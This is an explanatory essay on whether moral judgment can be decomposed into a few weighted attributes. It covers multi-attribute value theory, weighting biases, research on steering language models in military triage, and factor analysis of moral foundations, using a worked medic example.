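# Can human values be decomposed into a few measurable decision attributes?

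## What does it mean to score a moral decision on a few attributes?

Several fields represent moral judgment as scores on a short list of dimensions, such as need, fairness or loyalty. Decision analysts score a person's options, psychologists score people, and AI researchers use both kinds of score to steer language models toward one person's values. In each field, a rule turns the scores into a choice or a prediction.

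Suppose a medic reaches two casualties of an attack and can treat only one. Casualty A is the attacker and has the worse injuries. Casualty B is the victim. The medic scores both from 0 to 1 on two attributes, which are dimensions for scoring an option, a decision or a decision-maker. The two attributes are medical need and merit, which here means freedom from blame for the attack. A scores 0.9 on need and 0.1 on merit, while B scores 0.5 on need and 0.9 on merit. Each pair of scores is an attribute profile, the list of an option's or a person's scores on all the attributes in use.

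To decide whom to treat, the medic also needs a rule for combining the scores in each profile. The usual rule is the additive model, which multiplies each score by a weight and sums the results. A weight is how much a given change on one attribute counts toward the overall judgment. With a weight of 0.7 on need and 0.3 on merit, A's total is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 and B's is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62, so the medic treats A. With equal weights, the medic treats B instead.

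| Weight on need | Weight on merit | Total for A | Total for B | Medic treats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.62 | A |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.63 | 0.63 | either |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | B |

A leads by 0.4 on need and B leads by 0.8 on merit, so their totals are equal when need has twice the weight of merit. The tipping point is therefore where need has 2/3 of the total weight. Two medics can agree on every fact about the patients and still make opposite choices if one gives need a weight of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.6.

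The additive model is compensatory, meaning that enough of one attribute can make up for a lack of another, as B's merit makes up for lighter injuries in the last row. Other rules do not allow this. A medic who always treats the patient in greater need, and considers merit only to break ties, would treat A however blameless B was. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (Government Analysis Function, 2024), written for British civil servants, recommends the additive model as standard, but only when the trade-off between two attributes does not depend on the level of a third.

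The guide also warns against asking people how important each attribute is by name, a common mistake among inexperienced analysts. An attribute such as safety then gets a large weight even when the options barely differ on it. The guide recommends swing weighting, in which people judge how much it matters to move from the worst level on an attribute to the best. In the example of the two casualties, suppose the medic stretches the merit scale so that A scores 0 and B scores 1, but keeps the weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A now totals 0.63 and B 0.65, so B gets the treatment, although neither the patients nor the medic's values have changed. To keep the original judgment on the new scale, the medic would have to cut the weight on merit to about 0.26. A statement such as "merit counts for 30 percent" is therefore incomplete without the range of merit it refers to.

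### Criteria, traits and labels on choices

Decision analysts normally attach attributes to options. Keeney and Gregory (2005) write in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* that an attribute clarifies what an objective means and measures the consequences of different alternatives for that objective. Terms vary even within this field. The Government Analysis Function prefers "criterion" and notes that some sources write "attribute", while Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) note in *Generating Objectives* that what they call objectives, other writers call "criteria", "goals" or "value attributes". In the example, A's 0.9 on need is a criterion score because it describes A's condition and would be the same whichever medic arrived.

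In other work, an attribute is a trait of the person who decides. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) defines "key decision-maker attributes" as stable psychological traits that can lead experts to disagree on difficult choices. The work was part of In the Moment, a program of the US military research agency DARPA on AI for decisions such as battlefield triage. One of the program's attributes is "merit focus", which *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) defines as the extent to which someone prioritizes patients by the patients' moral responsibility for the situation. A merit focus score therefore describes the medic rather than the casualties.

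A third use attaches the attribute to the choice. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) built 62 triage scenarios in which each answer is labeled high or low on some attribute. The scenario's author assigned the labels, and at least one other researcher reviewed them. One attribute is moral desert, the tendency to favor patients with more moral merit, such as someone hurt while trying to help others. "Treat B" would count as a high-desert answer. It would probably also count as a low-fairness answer, since the paper defines fairness as valuing no person more because of group membership, identity or prior actions. Hu and colleagues use the term "decision-maker attribute" for both a person's tendency and the label on an answer.

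So "merit" in the example can refer to B's blamelessness, to the medic's concern with blame, or to the character of the decision to treat B. Knowing one of these is not enough to infer the others. If a medic treats A, we can infer only that the medic gives need a weight of at least 2/3, assuming the additive model holds and the scores are right. Medics with merit weights of 0.30 and 0.05 would both treat A and both be labeled "low desert", though one gives merit six times as much weight as the other. If instead one casualty scored 0.2 higher on need and the other 0.8 higher on merit, the tipping point would be a need weight of 0.8. The first medic would then treat the casualty with more merit, and the second would treat the one with more need.

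This is why researchers who want to measure traits ask each person many questions. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile requires 30 to 50 questions per person per scenario, more than they could ask. They asked fewer and represented each attribute as a probability distribution, which captures both the center and the spread of a person's choices.

Asking more questions does not help if the label names the wrong motive. A medic may treat B because B is a comrade or is more likely to survive, but the answer key would still record the choice as a concern for moral desert.

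A trait can also stay fixed while the labels change. Cohn and colleagues describe a medic who strongly wants to save as many lives as possible. The medic starts with the patients most likely to live and turns to the critical cases once enough are safe. They treat the switch as the same trait expressed in new circumstances. That is plausible, but the trait is hard to test unless the researcher says in advance when the switch should come, because any change in behavior could otherwise be explained as the same trait.

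AI systems add a target value for each attribute, which is easy to confuse with a weight. In *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model scores each possible response from 0 to 1 on each attribute. A separate step then picks the response whose scores are closest, by unweighted Euclidean distance, to the set of target values, called the alignment target.

Suppose someone applied the distance rule directly to the casualties, with a target of 0.7 on need and 0.3 on merit. A is 0.28 from the target and B is 0.63, so A comes first, as under the additive model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Now add casualty C, who has the worst injuries and no blame, and scores 1.0 on both attributes. C comes first under the additive model whatever the weights, but last under the distance rule, at 0.76, because C overshoots the target on both attributes. A weight is the value of having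 more of an attribute, whereas a target is a level, and the distance rule penalizes any departure from it. A target of 0.3 on merit makes sense as a description of how strongly a person's answers tend to express concern for merit. As a preference among patients, it would mean that the medic prefers those who are partly to blame over those who are blameless. Adams and colleagues avoid this error because they score responses rather than patients, and they note that other matching functions could weigh the attributes differently.

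### Why researchers want a decomposition

One reason to score decisions is to compare them. In *An Approach for Visualizing Comparison of Human and AI Decision-Making*, Phillips, Tanaka and Woods wanted to compare human triage decisions with an algorithm's in cases where experts disagree about the best plan. They reduced each treatment plan to five scores from 1 to 10 describing the person who made it: willingness to deny care, willingness to depart from policy, priority for patients' later quality of life, priority for the military mission, and readiness to value some lives above others. Their pilot had ten respondents, five without medical training, and the published figures are synthetic approximations of the answers. The paper demonstrates a way to compare decisions but offers little evidence that these five scores are the right ones.

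Scoring decisions on attributes is also meant to explain disagreement. If two experienced medics choose to treat different patients, they may differ in merit focus without either having made a mistake. Cohn and colleagues think this possibility matters most when there is no single correct answer, because an AI system designed to follow expert consensus then has none to follow.

The last motive is control over machines. Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, gave a small language model a case close to the one above, in which a car has injured a thief and the person who tried to stop the thief. The thief's injuries are more serious. Without further instruction, the model treated the thief first and cited severity. When instructed to show high moral desert, it treated the other person first and cited that person's greater "moral merit". In the terms of the worked example, the instructions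 in effect lowered the weight on need below the tipping point, though they specified no weight. This single demonstration shows that the attribute can change a choice, but it doesn't show that the model weighs merit as a person would.

Researchers can also infer priorities from choices. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) does this for emergency triage, where a system can err by missing an emergency or by sending someone to hospital needlessly. On one set of cases, GPT-5-mini identified 42% of the emergencies and referred 8% of the non-emergencies, which implies that it prioritized saving resources well ahead of safety. Plain-language instructions about how serious each error was relative to the other shifted the behavior of capable models toward the stated priorities. Describing a model's default as a trade-off lets a hospital object to it and change it.

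### Prediction, measurement and justification

The idea that values can be decomposed into a few attributes combines three separate claims. The predictive claim is that scores on a few attributes are enough to forecast what people will choose. The measurement claim is that the scores track a construct, meaning a real quality in people that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from answers or choices. The justification claim is that the attributes capture what makes a choice right.

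Three research traditions supply most of the methods, and they tend to make different claims. One of these, decision analysis, starts with the decision-maker's objectives and breaks them down until it reaches attributes that someone can quantify, as *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* summarizes it. Benjamin Franklin described a forerunner in a 1772 letter. He listed reasons for and against side by side and struck out groups that balanced, such as two on one side against three on the other, while conceding that reasons do not have the precision of algebraic quantities. Modern decision analysis is prescriptive in a limited sense. It indicates what people should choose if they are consistent with their stated preferences, but it leaves open whether those preferences are good.

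Psychometrics, the statistical study of psychological tests, infers traits from how people's answers to many questions vary together. According to *Evolutionary and differential psychology*, the field's best-known constructs, general intelligence and the five main personality traits, began with little or no explanatory purpose and are accepted because they are statistically robust and correlate with life outcomes. In choice experiments, people choose between options that differ on several attributes at once, and researchers estimate from those choices how much each attribute counts.

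Success on one claim does not establish the others. If every victim in an army medic's past cases was a comrade and every attacker was a stranger, a model that weights merit heavily would predict the medic's choices perfectly, but so would a model that weights loyalty heavily. The fit is therefore no reason to call the quantity "merit" rather than "loyalty". *From metric to model* makes the same point about software that rates advertisements for "attention" or "memory encoding", where a model may rely on a feature that does not measure the construct it is named after. Psychologists have long disagreed about how much this matters. *Putting Psychology to the Test* contrasts researchers who judge a model by its accuracy on new cases with the larger group who want it to be comprehensible and to reproduce known patterns of effects.

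*Validating a vignette-based instrument to study physician decision making in trauma triage* (2014) reports the opposite gap, a consistent score that fails to predict behavior at work. Physicians read short case descriptions and decided whether to transfer each patient. Their answers were internally consistent and moderately stable when they took the test again. The groups also differed as expected, with surgeons failing to transfer 13% of the patients who needed it, compared with 70% for emergency physicians. Yet physicians' error rates on the test had no detectable correlation with their error rates at work (−0.17 for sending too few patients and −0.03 for sending too many). The reported p-values imply that this comparison included only a few dozen physicians, so it could have missed a modest correlation.

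A model can also predict decisions accurately by using an attribute that does not justify them. In *The role of clinical and social criteria in intensive care unit admission*, Madeira, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) found evidence from simulated admissions that a patient's race or gender may sway experienced clinicians who intend to decide by clinical signs. If race does sway them, a model of their choices would be more accurate if it gave race a weight, but that would not make race a reason to admit one patient before another.

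A rule can also be right, or at least have official backing, and predict behavior badly. The Israeli Medical Association once told medical staff at the scene of terror attacks to treat Israeli civilian victims, Jewish and Arab, first. Its ethics committee later dropped that instruction and told staff to go by medical urgency alone, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Terror triage*. The new rule matches the first row of the table, which puts all the weight on need. A representative of ZAKA, an Israeli emergency volunteer organization, told the news agency TPS that the group by definition helps victims before the terrorist (The Jewish Press, 2015). ZAKA's chairman had earlier defended making that distinction despite the ethical code. If the representative described the practice accurately, anyone who used the association's rule to predict what ZAKA's volunteers will do would get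 cases like A and B wrong.

The old instruction also shows how hard it is to infer an attribute from a choice. It came from a Talmudic principle that the poor of one's own city take precedence. That principle concerns belonging to a community more than guilt, but either reason puts B ahead of A. Rabbi Yuval Cherlow, who headed the religion and ethics department at the Jerusalem Center of Ethics, objected that the new guidelines allowed the medical crew to consider only one factor. His objection was about justification, so predicting more accurately what crews do would not have answered it.

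## When can scores on separate attributes be added up?

In the example of the two casualties, the medic scored need and merit separately and then added the weighted scores. This is sound only if the medic's preferences have a certain structure. Multi-attribute value theory starts from a person's ranking of options, with no numbers attached, and gives the conditions under which an additive model can reproduce that ranking.

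The economist Gerard Debreu proved the central theorem in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960). In a related approach, conjoint measurement, researchers derive scales for several attributes at once from a ranking of their combinations. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* traces its additive form to Debreu's paper and to a 1964 paper by R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey. Raiffa and Keeney (1975), *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, is the manuscript of the standard textbook on applying the theory to practical decisions, published in 1976.

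### Preferential independence

The main condition is preferential independence, which holds for a set of attributes if preferences over that set do not depend on the fixed levels of the other attributes. Suppose the medic also considers how long it takes to reach each casualty. If the medic would treat A before B when both are two minutes away, the medic would presumably do the same when both are five minutes away. The shared delay gives no reason to change the trade-off between need and merit, so the condition holds for those two attributes.

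The result is different if the chance that treatment will work replaces travel time. If treatment would probably save either casualty, the medic treats A, whose injuries are worse. If treatment can save neither, worse injuries no longer give the medic a strong reason to go to A, and the medic may choose to comfort B, the victim. The preference reverses even though the scores on need and merit are the same in both situations.

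No additive model can reproduce both choices. The two casualties always have the same score on the third attribute, so it adds the same amount to both totals. The difference between the totals then depends only on need and merit, and it cannot change sign.

Concern for fairness can break the condition too. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes a case at Woodward-Clyde, a group of engineering consultancies whose planners wanted to quantify its objectives. One proposal split base pay into three attributes, one for each grade of professional staff. The planners had to judge how much of the firm's retained earnings they would give up to fund a raise for the lowest grade. Their answer depended on what the higher grades received. If those grades got large raises, it seemed reasonable to give up more to bring the lowest grade up to a comparable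 level.

Attributes are mutually preferentially independent if every subset of them is preferentially independent of the rest. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, state the result that follows from Debreu's work: with three or more attributes, an additive value function exists if and only if this condition holds. The theorem also needs some technical assumptions. The person must be able to rank all the options without cycles, small changes in an option must not cause jumps in the ranking, and at least three attributes must actually affect it. The value function then has the form

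v(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ),

where each vᵢ runs from 0 at the worst level of its attribute to 1 at the best, and the weights sum to 1. On that normalization, the scores and weights are unique.

To get numbers from a ranking, we can use a fixed improvement in merit, say from 0.1 to 0.3, as a yardstick. We start from a low level of need and find the higher level at which the extra need counts as much to the medic as that improvement in merit. Then we do the same from the new level. Each step in need matches the same improvement in merit, so the steps are equal in value, and counting them gives a scale for need. If the conditions of the theorem hold, different yardsticks give consistent scales.

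### The extra condition for two attributes

With only two attributes, preferential independence is a weak condition. It holds if the medic always prefers to treat the patient with more need when merit is equal, and the patient with more merit when need is equal. The table below shows how one medic ranks nine possible patients, where 9 is the patient the medic would treat first.

| | Low merit | Medium merit | High merit |
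|---|---|---|---|
| **Low need** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Medium need** | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| **High need** | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The numbers rise along every row and down every column, so preferential independence holds, but no additive model fits. The medic puts low need with medium merit (3) above medium need with low merit (2). In an additive model, going from low to medium merit must then be worth more than going from low to medium need. The medic also puts medium need with high merit (8) above high need with medium merit (7), so going from medium to high merit must be worth more than going from medium to high need. Together, these two steps make the full rise in merit worth more than the full rise in need. An additive model would therefore put low need with high merit above high need with low merit, but the medic puts it below (4 versus 6).

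This medic violates a condition called double cancellation. *Notes on separability* (2023) states it in symbols, where ≻ means "is preferred to": if (x₁, y₁) ≻ (x₂, y₂) and (x₂, y₃) ≻ (x₃, y₁), then (x₁, y₃) ≻ (x₃, y₂). In an additive model, adding the two premises puts the scores for x₂ and y₁ on both sides, so they cancel. For two attributes, under the same technical assumptions, an additive function exists if and only if double cancellation holds.

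### Why separate scoring needs a further assumption

The theorem guarantees that additive scales exist, but they may not be the scales people find natural. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, use momentum as an example of a quantity that depends on two attributes, mass and velocity. Momentum is the product of the two, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Since taking logarithms preserves order, we can rank objects by momentum by adding the logarithms of their mass and velocity, but adding mass to velocity directly would often give the wrong ranking.

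Smith and Dyer wrote their paper as an argument about this problem. They had been reviewing a study for the US Air Force that compared 43 system concepts by adding up scores on 134 attributes. Smith thought mutual preferential independence was enough to justify the sum. Dyer replied that it was enough only if the analysts had set each attribute's scale using explicit trade-offs with another attribute, which almost no one does because the questions are so hard to answer. Analysts usually ask about one attribute at a time, for example which level is halfway in value between the worst and the best.

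Smith and Dyer give the example of a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a function of consumption. This person's preferences satisfy mutual preferential independence. If asked which quality of life is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, the person would naturally answer 0.6. But the scores can be added only on a logarithmic scale, where the halfway point is about 0.45.

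The error can change a decision. Suppose the person compares 2 years in perfect health with 18 years at quality 0.5, with the same consumption in both. The longer life is better by the person's own formula, at 2.12 against 1.41. An analyst who added the natural scores for quality (from 0.2 to 1) and length (from 0 to 50 years) with equal weights would instead rank the shorter life higher, at 0.60 against 0.49.

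Separate scoring therefore requires a further assumption, called difference independence, that an improvement on one attribute counts as equally large whatever the levels of the others. The person in the example violates this assumption because they value better health more in a longer life. By scoring merit without considering need, the medic assumes that a given difference in merit matters as much between two dying patients as between two with minor cuts.

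Some theorists object that comparing the sizes of improvements has no clear meaning, because no choice shows whether one improvement is bigger than another. Smith proposed asking instead how much money a person would pay for each improvement. But to add those sums, an analyst must assume that what a person would pay for an improvement does not depend on the other attributes or on how much money the person has. Smith conceded that this assumption amounts to difference independence again. The method also requires an attribute measured in money, which many moral decisions lack.

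### Adding up under risk

The results so far concern outcomes that are certain. A medic or a relief agency often chooses between gambles, and a model that ranks sure outcomes correctly may not rank gambles correctly. *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory* (von Winterfeldt and Fischer, 1973) therefore treats the two kinds of choice separately and describes tests for telling the models apart. For gambles, decision theorists use a utility function, which ranks each gamble by its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes' utilities.

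Suppose a flood has cut off two villages, and a relief agency must choose between two plans. Under the shared-fate plan, there is a 50% chance that everyone in both villages survives and a 50% chance that no one does. Under the split-fate plan, everyone in exactly one village survives, and a fair coin determines which. Each village has a 50% chance of survival under either plan. If each village's survival is treated as an attribute, the two attributes are additively independent when the agency is indifferent between any two gambles that, like these plans, have the same probabilities for each attribute considered separately. An additive utility function exists if and only if this condition holds.

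Many people would not be indifferent. Someone who thinks it unfair for one village to live while the other dies may prefer the shared-fate plan, and someone who most wants to avoid losing everyone will prefer the split-fate plan. Either preference rules out an additive utility function.

A weaker condition, mutual utility independence, holds if the agency's preferences between gambles on either village do not depend on the fixed outcome in the other. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities of the outcomes in the first and second villages, each ranging from 0 if no one survives to 1 if everyone does. Let k₁ be the total utility of saving only the first village and k₂ that of saving only the second, on a scale where saving both has utility 1.

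For a fixed outcome in the second village, utility independence implies that total utility U rises in a straight line as u₁ goes from 0 to 1. The line starts at k₂u₂, where no one in the first village survives, and ends at k₁ + (1 − k₁)u₂, where everyone does. The equation of that line simplifies to

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

If k₁ and k₂ sum to 1, the last term disappears and the function is additive. Otherwise the function is multiplicative, because it can be written as a product: 1 + KU = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂), where K = (1 − k₁ − k₂)/(k₁k₂). With more attributes, the product has one factor for each. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* shows how to establish either form with only as many assumptions as there are attributes. Each assumption concerns a trade-off between two attributes or a gamble on one, so a decision-maker can reasonably check it.

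If k₁ = k₂ = 0.3, the formula becomes U = 0.3u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.4u₁u₂. A balanced outcome, with a utility of 0.5 for each village, scores 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.40. A lopsided outcome, with 1 for one village and 0 for the other, scores 0.30. Addition with equal weights gives both outcomes 0.50. The table compares these results with those for k₁ = k₂ = 0.7, where the last term is negative.

| Outcome or plan | Equal-weight sum | k₁ = k₂ = 0.3 | k₁ = k₂ = 0.7 |
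|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Lopsided (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Shared-fate plan | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Split-fate plan | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The product term is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one attribute depends on the level of another. When both constants are 0.3, saving the first village adds 0.3 if the second is lost but 0.7 if the second is safe. When both are 0.7, saving the first adds 0.7 if the second is lost but 0.3 if it is safe.

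A sum can rank guaranteed outcomes correctly even when the utility function contains an interaction. With both constants at 0.3, the product form is (1 + 4u₁/3)(1 + 4u₂/3), and its logarithm is a sum of one term for each village. That sum ranks guaranteed outcomes exactly as U does. Only the agency's choices between gambles rule out addition. Anyone who claims that two moral attributes interact therefore needs to specify whether the claim concerns guaranteed outcomes or gambles, and on which scales.

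### Weights and ranges

Even when an additive model fits, a weight has no meaning without the range of its attribute, as the stretched merit scale showed. In the formula for v(x), a weight is the value of moving from the worst level of its attribute to the best. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives the example of a job seeker who sincerely regards salary as the most important goal but would not take an otherwise worse job for an extra 10 Finnish marks.

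For the same reason, "how important is fairness?" has no definite answer if it means what weight fairness should get. Suppose a health ministry is comparing plans for new clinics. The plans prevent between 100 and 200 deaths a year and cost between $2 million and $5 million. The ministry measures fairness by the gap in waiting times between rich and poor districts, which ranges from zero to 30 days.

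In swing weighting, an official imagines a plan that is worst on every attribute and chooses which attribute to raise to its best level first. That swing gets 100 points, and the official rates the other swings against it. Suppose the official gives 100 points to preventing 100 more deaths, 60 to closing a 30-day waiting gap and 40 to saving $3 million. Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Now suppose the gap is at most 3 days in all the remaining plans. If every day of the gap matters equally, closing it is worth only 6 points, and the weight on fairness falls to about 0.04, even though the official cares about fairness as much as before.

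An analyst can check the weights by asking how many deaths a plan that leaves the 30-day gap open would have to prevent to be as good as one that closes the gap but prevents only 100. An official who answers 160, and who values each death prevented equally, treats the full swing in fairness as worth 60% of the full swing in deaths, which agrees with the 60 points.

In experiments, people adjust their weights to the range much less than the theory requires. Researchers measure this adjustment with an index that is 0 if people do not change their weights and 1 if they change them by the right amount. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the index as 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with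 swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 with trade-off questions. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* also reports too little adjustment with both methods it tested, a direct rating of weight ratios and a regression procedure. Monat gives the average index in that study as 0.34.

A shortfall of this size can change which option wins. In Monat's example, a buyer compares three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100 and gives price a weight of 0.7. The cheapest car is worse than the most expensive one on fuel economy, performance and style. If the analyst makes the $200 difference span the whole price scale without adjusting the weights, the cheapest car wins by 7.0 to 3.0. The most expensive car wins easily if the analyst adjusts the weights fully, but the cheapest still wins, by about 5.1 to 4.9, if the analyst adjusts them only as much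 as Fischer's subjects did in swing weighting.

People may adjust their weights so little because they already have a range in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked college students to weight attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants, and found that the weights barely changed with the range. Monat also describes six experiments by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron, five of which found no sensitivity to the range. The exception used invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills that people could not relate to anything they knew. Beattie and Baron suggested that people have a "true weight" for an attribute, which stays the same across contexts and may have a moral basis.

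Monat's solution is to fix the ends of each scale at the best and worst levels the decision-maker can imagine, rather than the best and worst among the available options. People can then use the importance weights that come naturally to them. This makes the question about fairness answerable, but only because it supplies a range. Two people who imagine different extremes of unfairness could still mean different things by the same weight.

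Trade-off questions can also produce biased weights. In these questions, people raise one attribute from its worst level until two options seem equally good. If they stop too soon, the weights are wrong, and the direction of the error depends on which attribute they adjust. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, found a significant bias of this kind among 336 people choosing between apartments described by three attributes. They reduced it by asking one set of questions based on the most important attribute and another based on the least important.

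### How splitting an attribute changes its weight

An attribute's total weight should also stay the same when an analyst describes it in more detail. If fairness has a weight of 0.3 and the analyst splits it into fairness between districts and fairness between age groups, the two parts should together get 0.3. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three, four, five or six attributes that described the same three objectives. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The bias appeared with several weighting methods, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from judgments of whole options.

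*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes one explanation, which is that people start by dividing the weight equally and then adjust too little. Someone who didn't adjust would give each of three objectives a third of the weight. If the analyst split one objective into two attributes, the same person would give each of the four attributes a quarter, and the split objective's combined weight would rise from a third to a half. Whoever writes the list of attributes can therefore change the result without arguing for any particular value.

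The bias varies more between individuals than group averages suggest. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) point out in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that a group's average may describe none of its members. Pöyhönen reports a later experiment in which splitting an attribute lowered its weight for some people and raised it for others.

Pöyhönen attributes many of these effects to people's tendency to express only the order of the attributes and to prefer round numbers close to the starting value. The same person might score four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70 if the method starts by giving the least important one 10 points, but 70, 80, 90 and 100 if it starts by giving the most important one 100. The most important attribute would have a weight of 0.50 in the first case and 0.29 in the second. A difference of that size between two people's weights may therefore reflect the questionnaire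 rather than their values.

### Other ways to combine attributes

Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process is a popular alternative. People compare attributes two at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 ("equally important") to 9 ("extremely more important"). A calculation turns the answers into weights. People find the questions easy, but the questions usually leave out the range of each attribute, so they have the same fault as the question about fairness.

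Another problem is that the weights depend on which numbers the verbal scale assigns to its phrases. In an experiment that Pöyhönen describes, "strongly more important" stood for a ratio of 5 on the standard scale and 2.33 on an alternative one. People chose the phrase about equally often on the two scales, in 22% and 18% of their answers. With two attributes, that answer would give the more important one a weight of 0.83 on the standard scale and 0.70 on the alternative.

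Critics of the process have focused on rank reversal, in which adding a new option changes the order of the old ones. This can happen because the standard procedure divides each option's score on an attribute by the total for all the options. Suppose option P scores 6 and 3 on two equally weighted attributes, and option Q scores 3 and 5. After the division, P leads by 0.52 to 0.48. If option R is added with scores of 9 and 1, the totals change, and Q leads P by 0.36 to 0.33, with R last at 0.31.

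Many researchers reply that the division causes the problem, not the paired comparisons. An analyst can keep Saaty's style of question and avoid rank reversal by scoring options on fixed scales and stating the range of each attribute. The process then becomes another way to elicit the weights of an additive model, and it needs the same independence conditions.

Other rules do not let a high score on one attribute make up for a low score on another. The medic who considers merit only to break ties follows a lexicographic rule, which takes attributes strictly in order of importance. This rule satisfies preferential independence but violates the assumption that small changes do not cause jumps. If need and merit vary continuously, no numerical function, additive or not, can represent the ranking. The rule is also hard to defend when differences in need are tiny, since a patient with a need of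 0.501 comes before one with 0.500 even if the second has far more merit.

A defender can reply that medics use coarse categories of need, which turn tiny differences into ties. If need comes in steps of 0.1, an additive model with a weight above about 0.91 on need gives the same ranking as theirs, because one step in need then outweighs any difference in merit. But the categories have to be fixed in advance. Suppose the medic instead treats any two patients whose need differs by less than 0.1 as tied. Let X score 0.50 on need and 0.9 on merit, Y 0.58 and 0.5, and Z 0.66 and 0.1. The medic puts X before Y and Y before Z on merit, but Z before X on need. These preferences form a cycle, so no model that ranks the patients can reproduce them.

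Threshold rules exclude any option that falls below a minimum on some attribute. An ethics committee might reject every medical trial that lacks the patients' consent, whatever its benefits. This breaks preferential independence because the committee trades cost against benefit when patients have consented but considers all trials without consent equally unacceptable. When an attribute is a matter of degree, a sharp limit may be easier to enforce and harder to bargain away, but a minimum of 0.50 treats 0.49 and 0.51 as completely different. The committee can also apply the minimum first and then add up scores for the options that pass.

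### Checking the conditions

The theorems establish when a ranking has an additive form. They give no reason to expect that anyone's moral preferences meet the conditions.

Analysts need evidence to tell whether a particular person meets the conditions. Pöyhönen notes that attributes often fail preferential independence and that most analysts never check, because the additive model is simple and its weights are easy to interpret. Smith and Dyer recommend asking whether trade-offs between two attributes depend on the levels of the others, and whether the size of an improvement on one attribute depends on the levels of the others.

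If the answer is yes, the analyst may still find better attributes. For the consultancy, average pay and the gap between grades might satisfy the conditions even though the pay of each grade does not. A failed test may therefore count against a particular list of attributes without showing that the person's values cannot be decomposed.

Some tests count against addition for the attributes people see. Birnbaum (2021), in *Multiattribute judgment*, asked people how likely they were to accept a new COVID-19 vaccine, given its price, risks and effectiveness. He presented the attributes alone, in pairs and all together to test whether each contributed a fixed amount. The judgments fit neither an additive model nor one that averaged the attributes with constant weights.

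## How many moral dimensions have psychologists found?

A decision analyst can ask a client which attributes matter, but psychologists have looked for a list that describes people in general. To find one, they have asked thousands of people moral questions and studied which answers go together. The best-known lists range from one dimension to nineteen. They differ partly because researchers disagree about how moral judgment works, and partly because researchers asked different questions and divided the dimensions more or less finely.

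### Factors in a table of correlations

Psychologists usually look for moral dimensions with factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many measures with a smaller number of underlying dimensions, called factors. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), for example, has six questions on each of five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) gives the correlations among the five scores for 1,282 Norwegians, who serve as its human benchmark for language models.

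| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fairness** | 0.61 | | | |
| **Loyalty** | 0.37 | 0.30 | | |
| **Authority** | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.67 | |
| **Purity** | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

People who score high on loyalty also tend to score high on authority and purity. Suppose one factor lies behind all three. In standard units, a person's score on scale i is then

zᵢ = λᵢf + eᵢ,

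where f is the person's position on the factor, λᵢ (the loading) is how closely the scale follows the factor, and eᵢ is whatever the factor leaves unexplained. If the unexplained parts of two scales are unrelated, the correlation between the scales is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.81 for loyalty, 0.82 for authority and 0.79 for purity give correlations of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.65, all within 0.01 of the real ones.

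That match is weak evidence, because three adjustable loadings can usually fit three correlations. Care and fairness provide a better test. Care would need a loading of about 0.36 on the same factor to match its correlations with the other three scales, and fairness would need about 0.25. Their correlation with each other would then be 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09, but it is actually 0.61. Higher loadings would narrow that gap but overstate how strongly care and fairness correlate with authority. Adding a second factor for care and fairness accounts for their high correlation with each other without overstating their correlations with authority.

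### Choosing the number of factors

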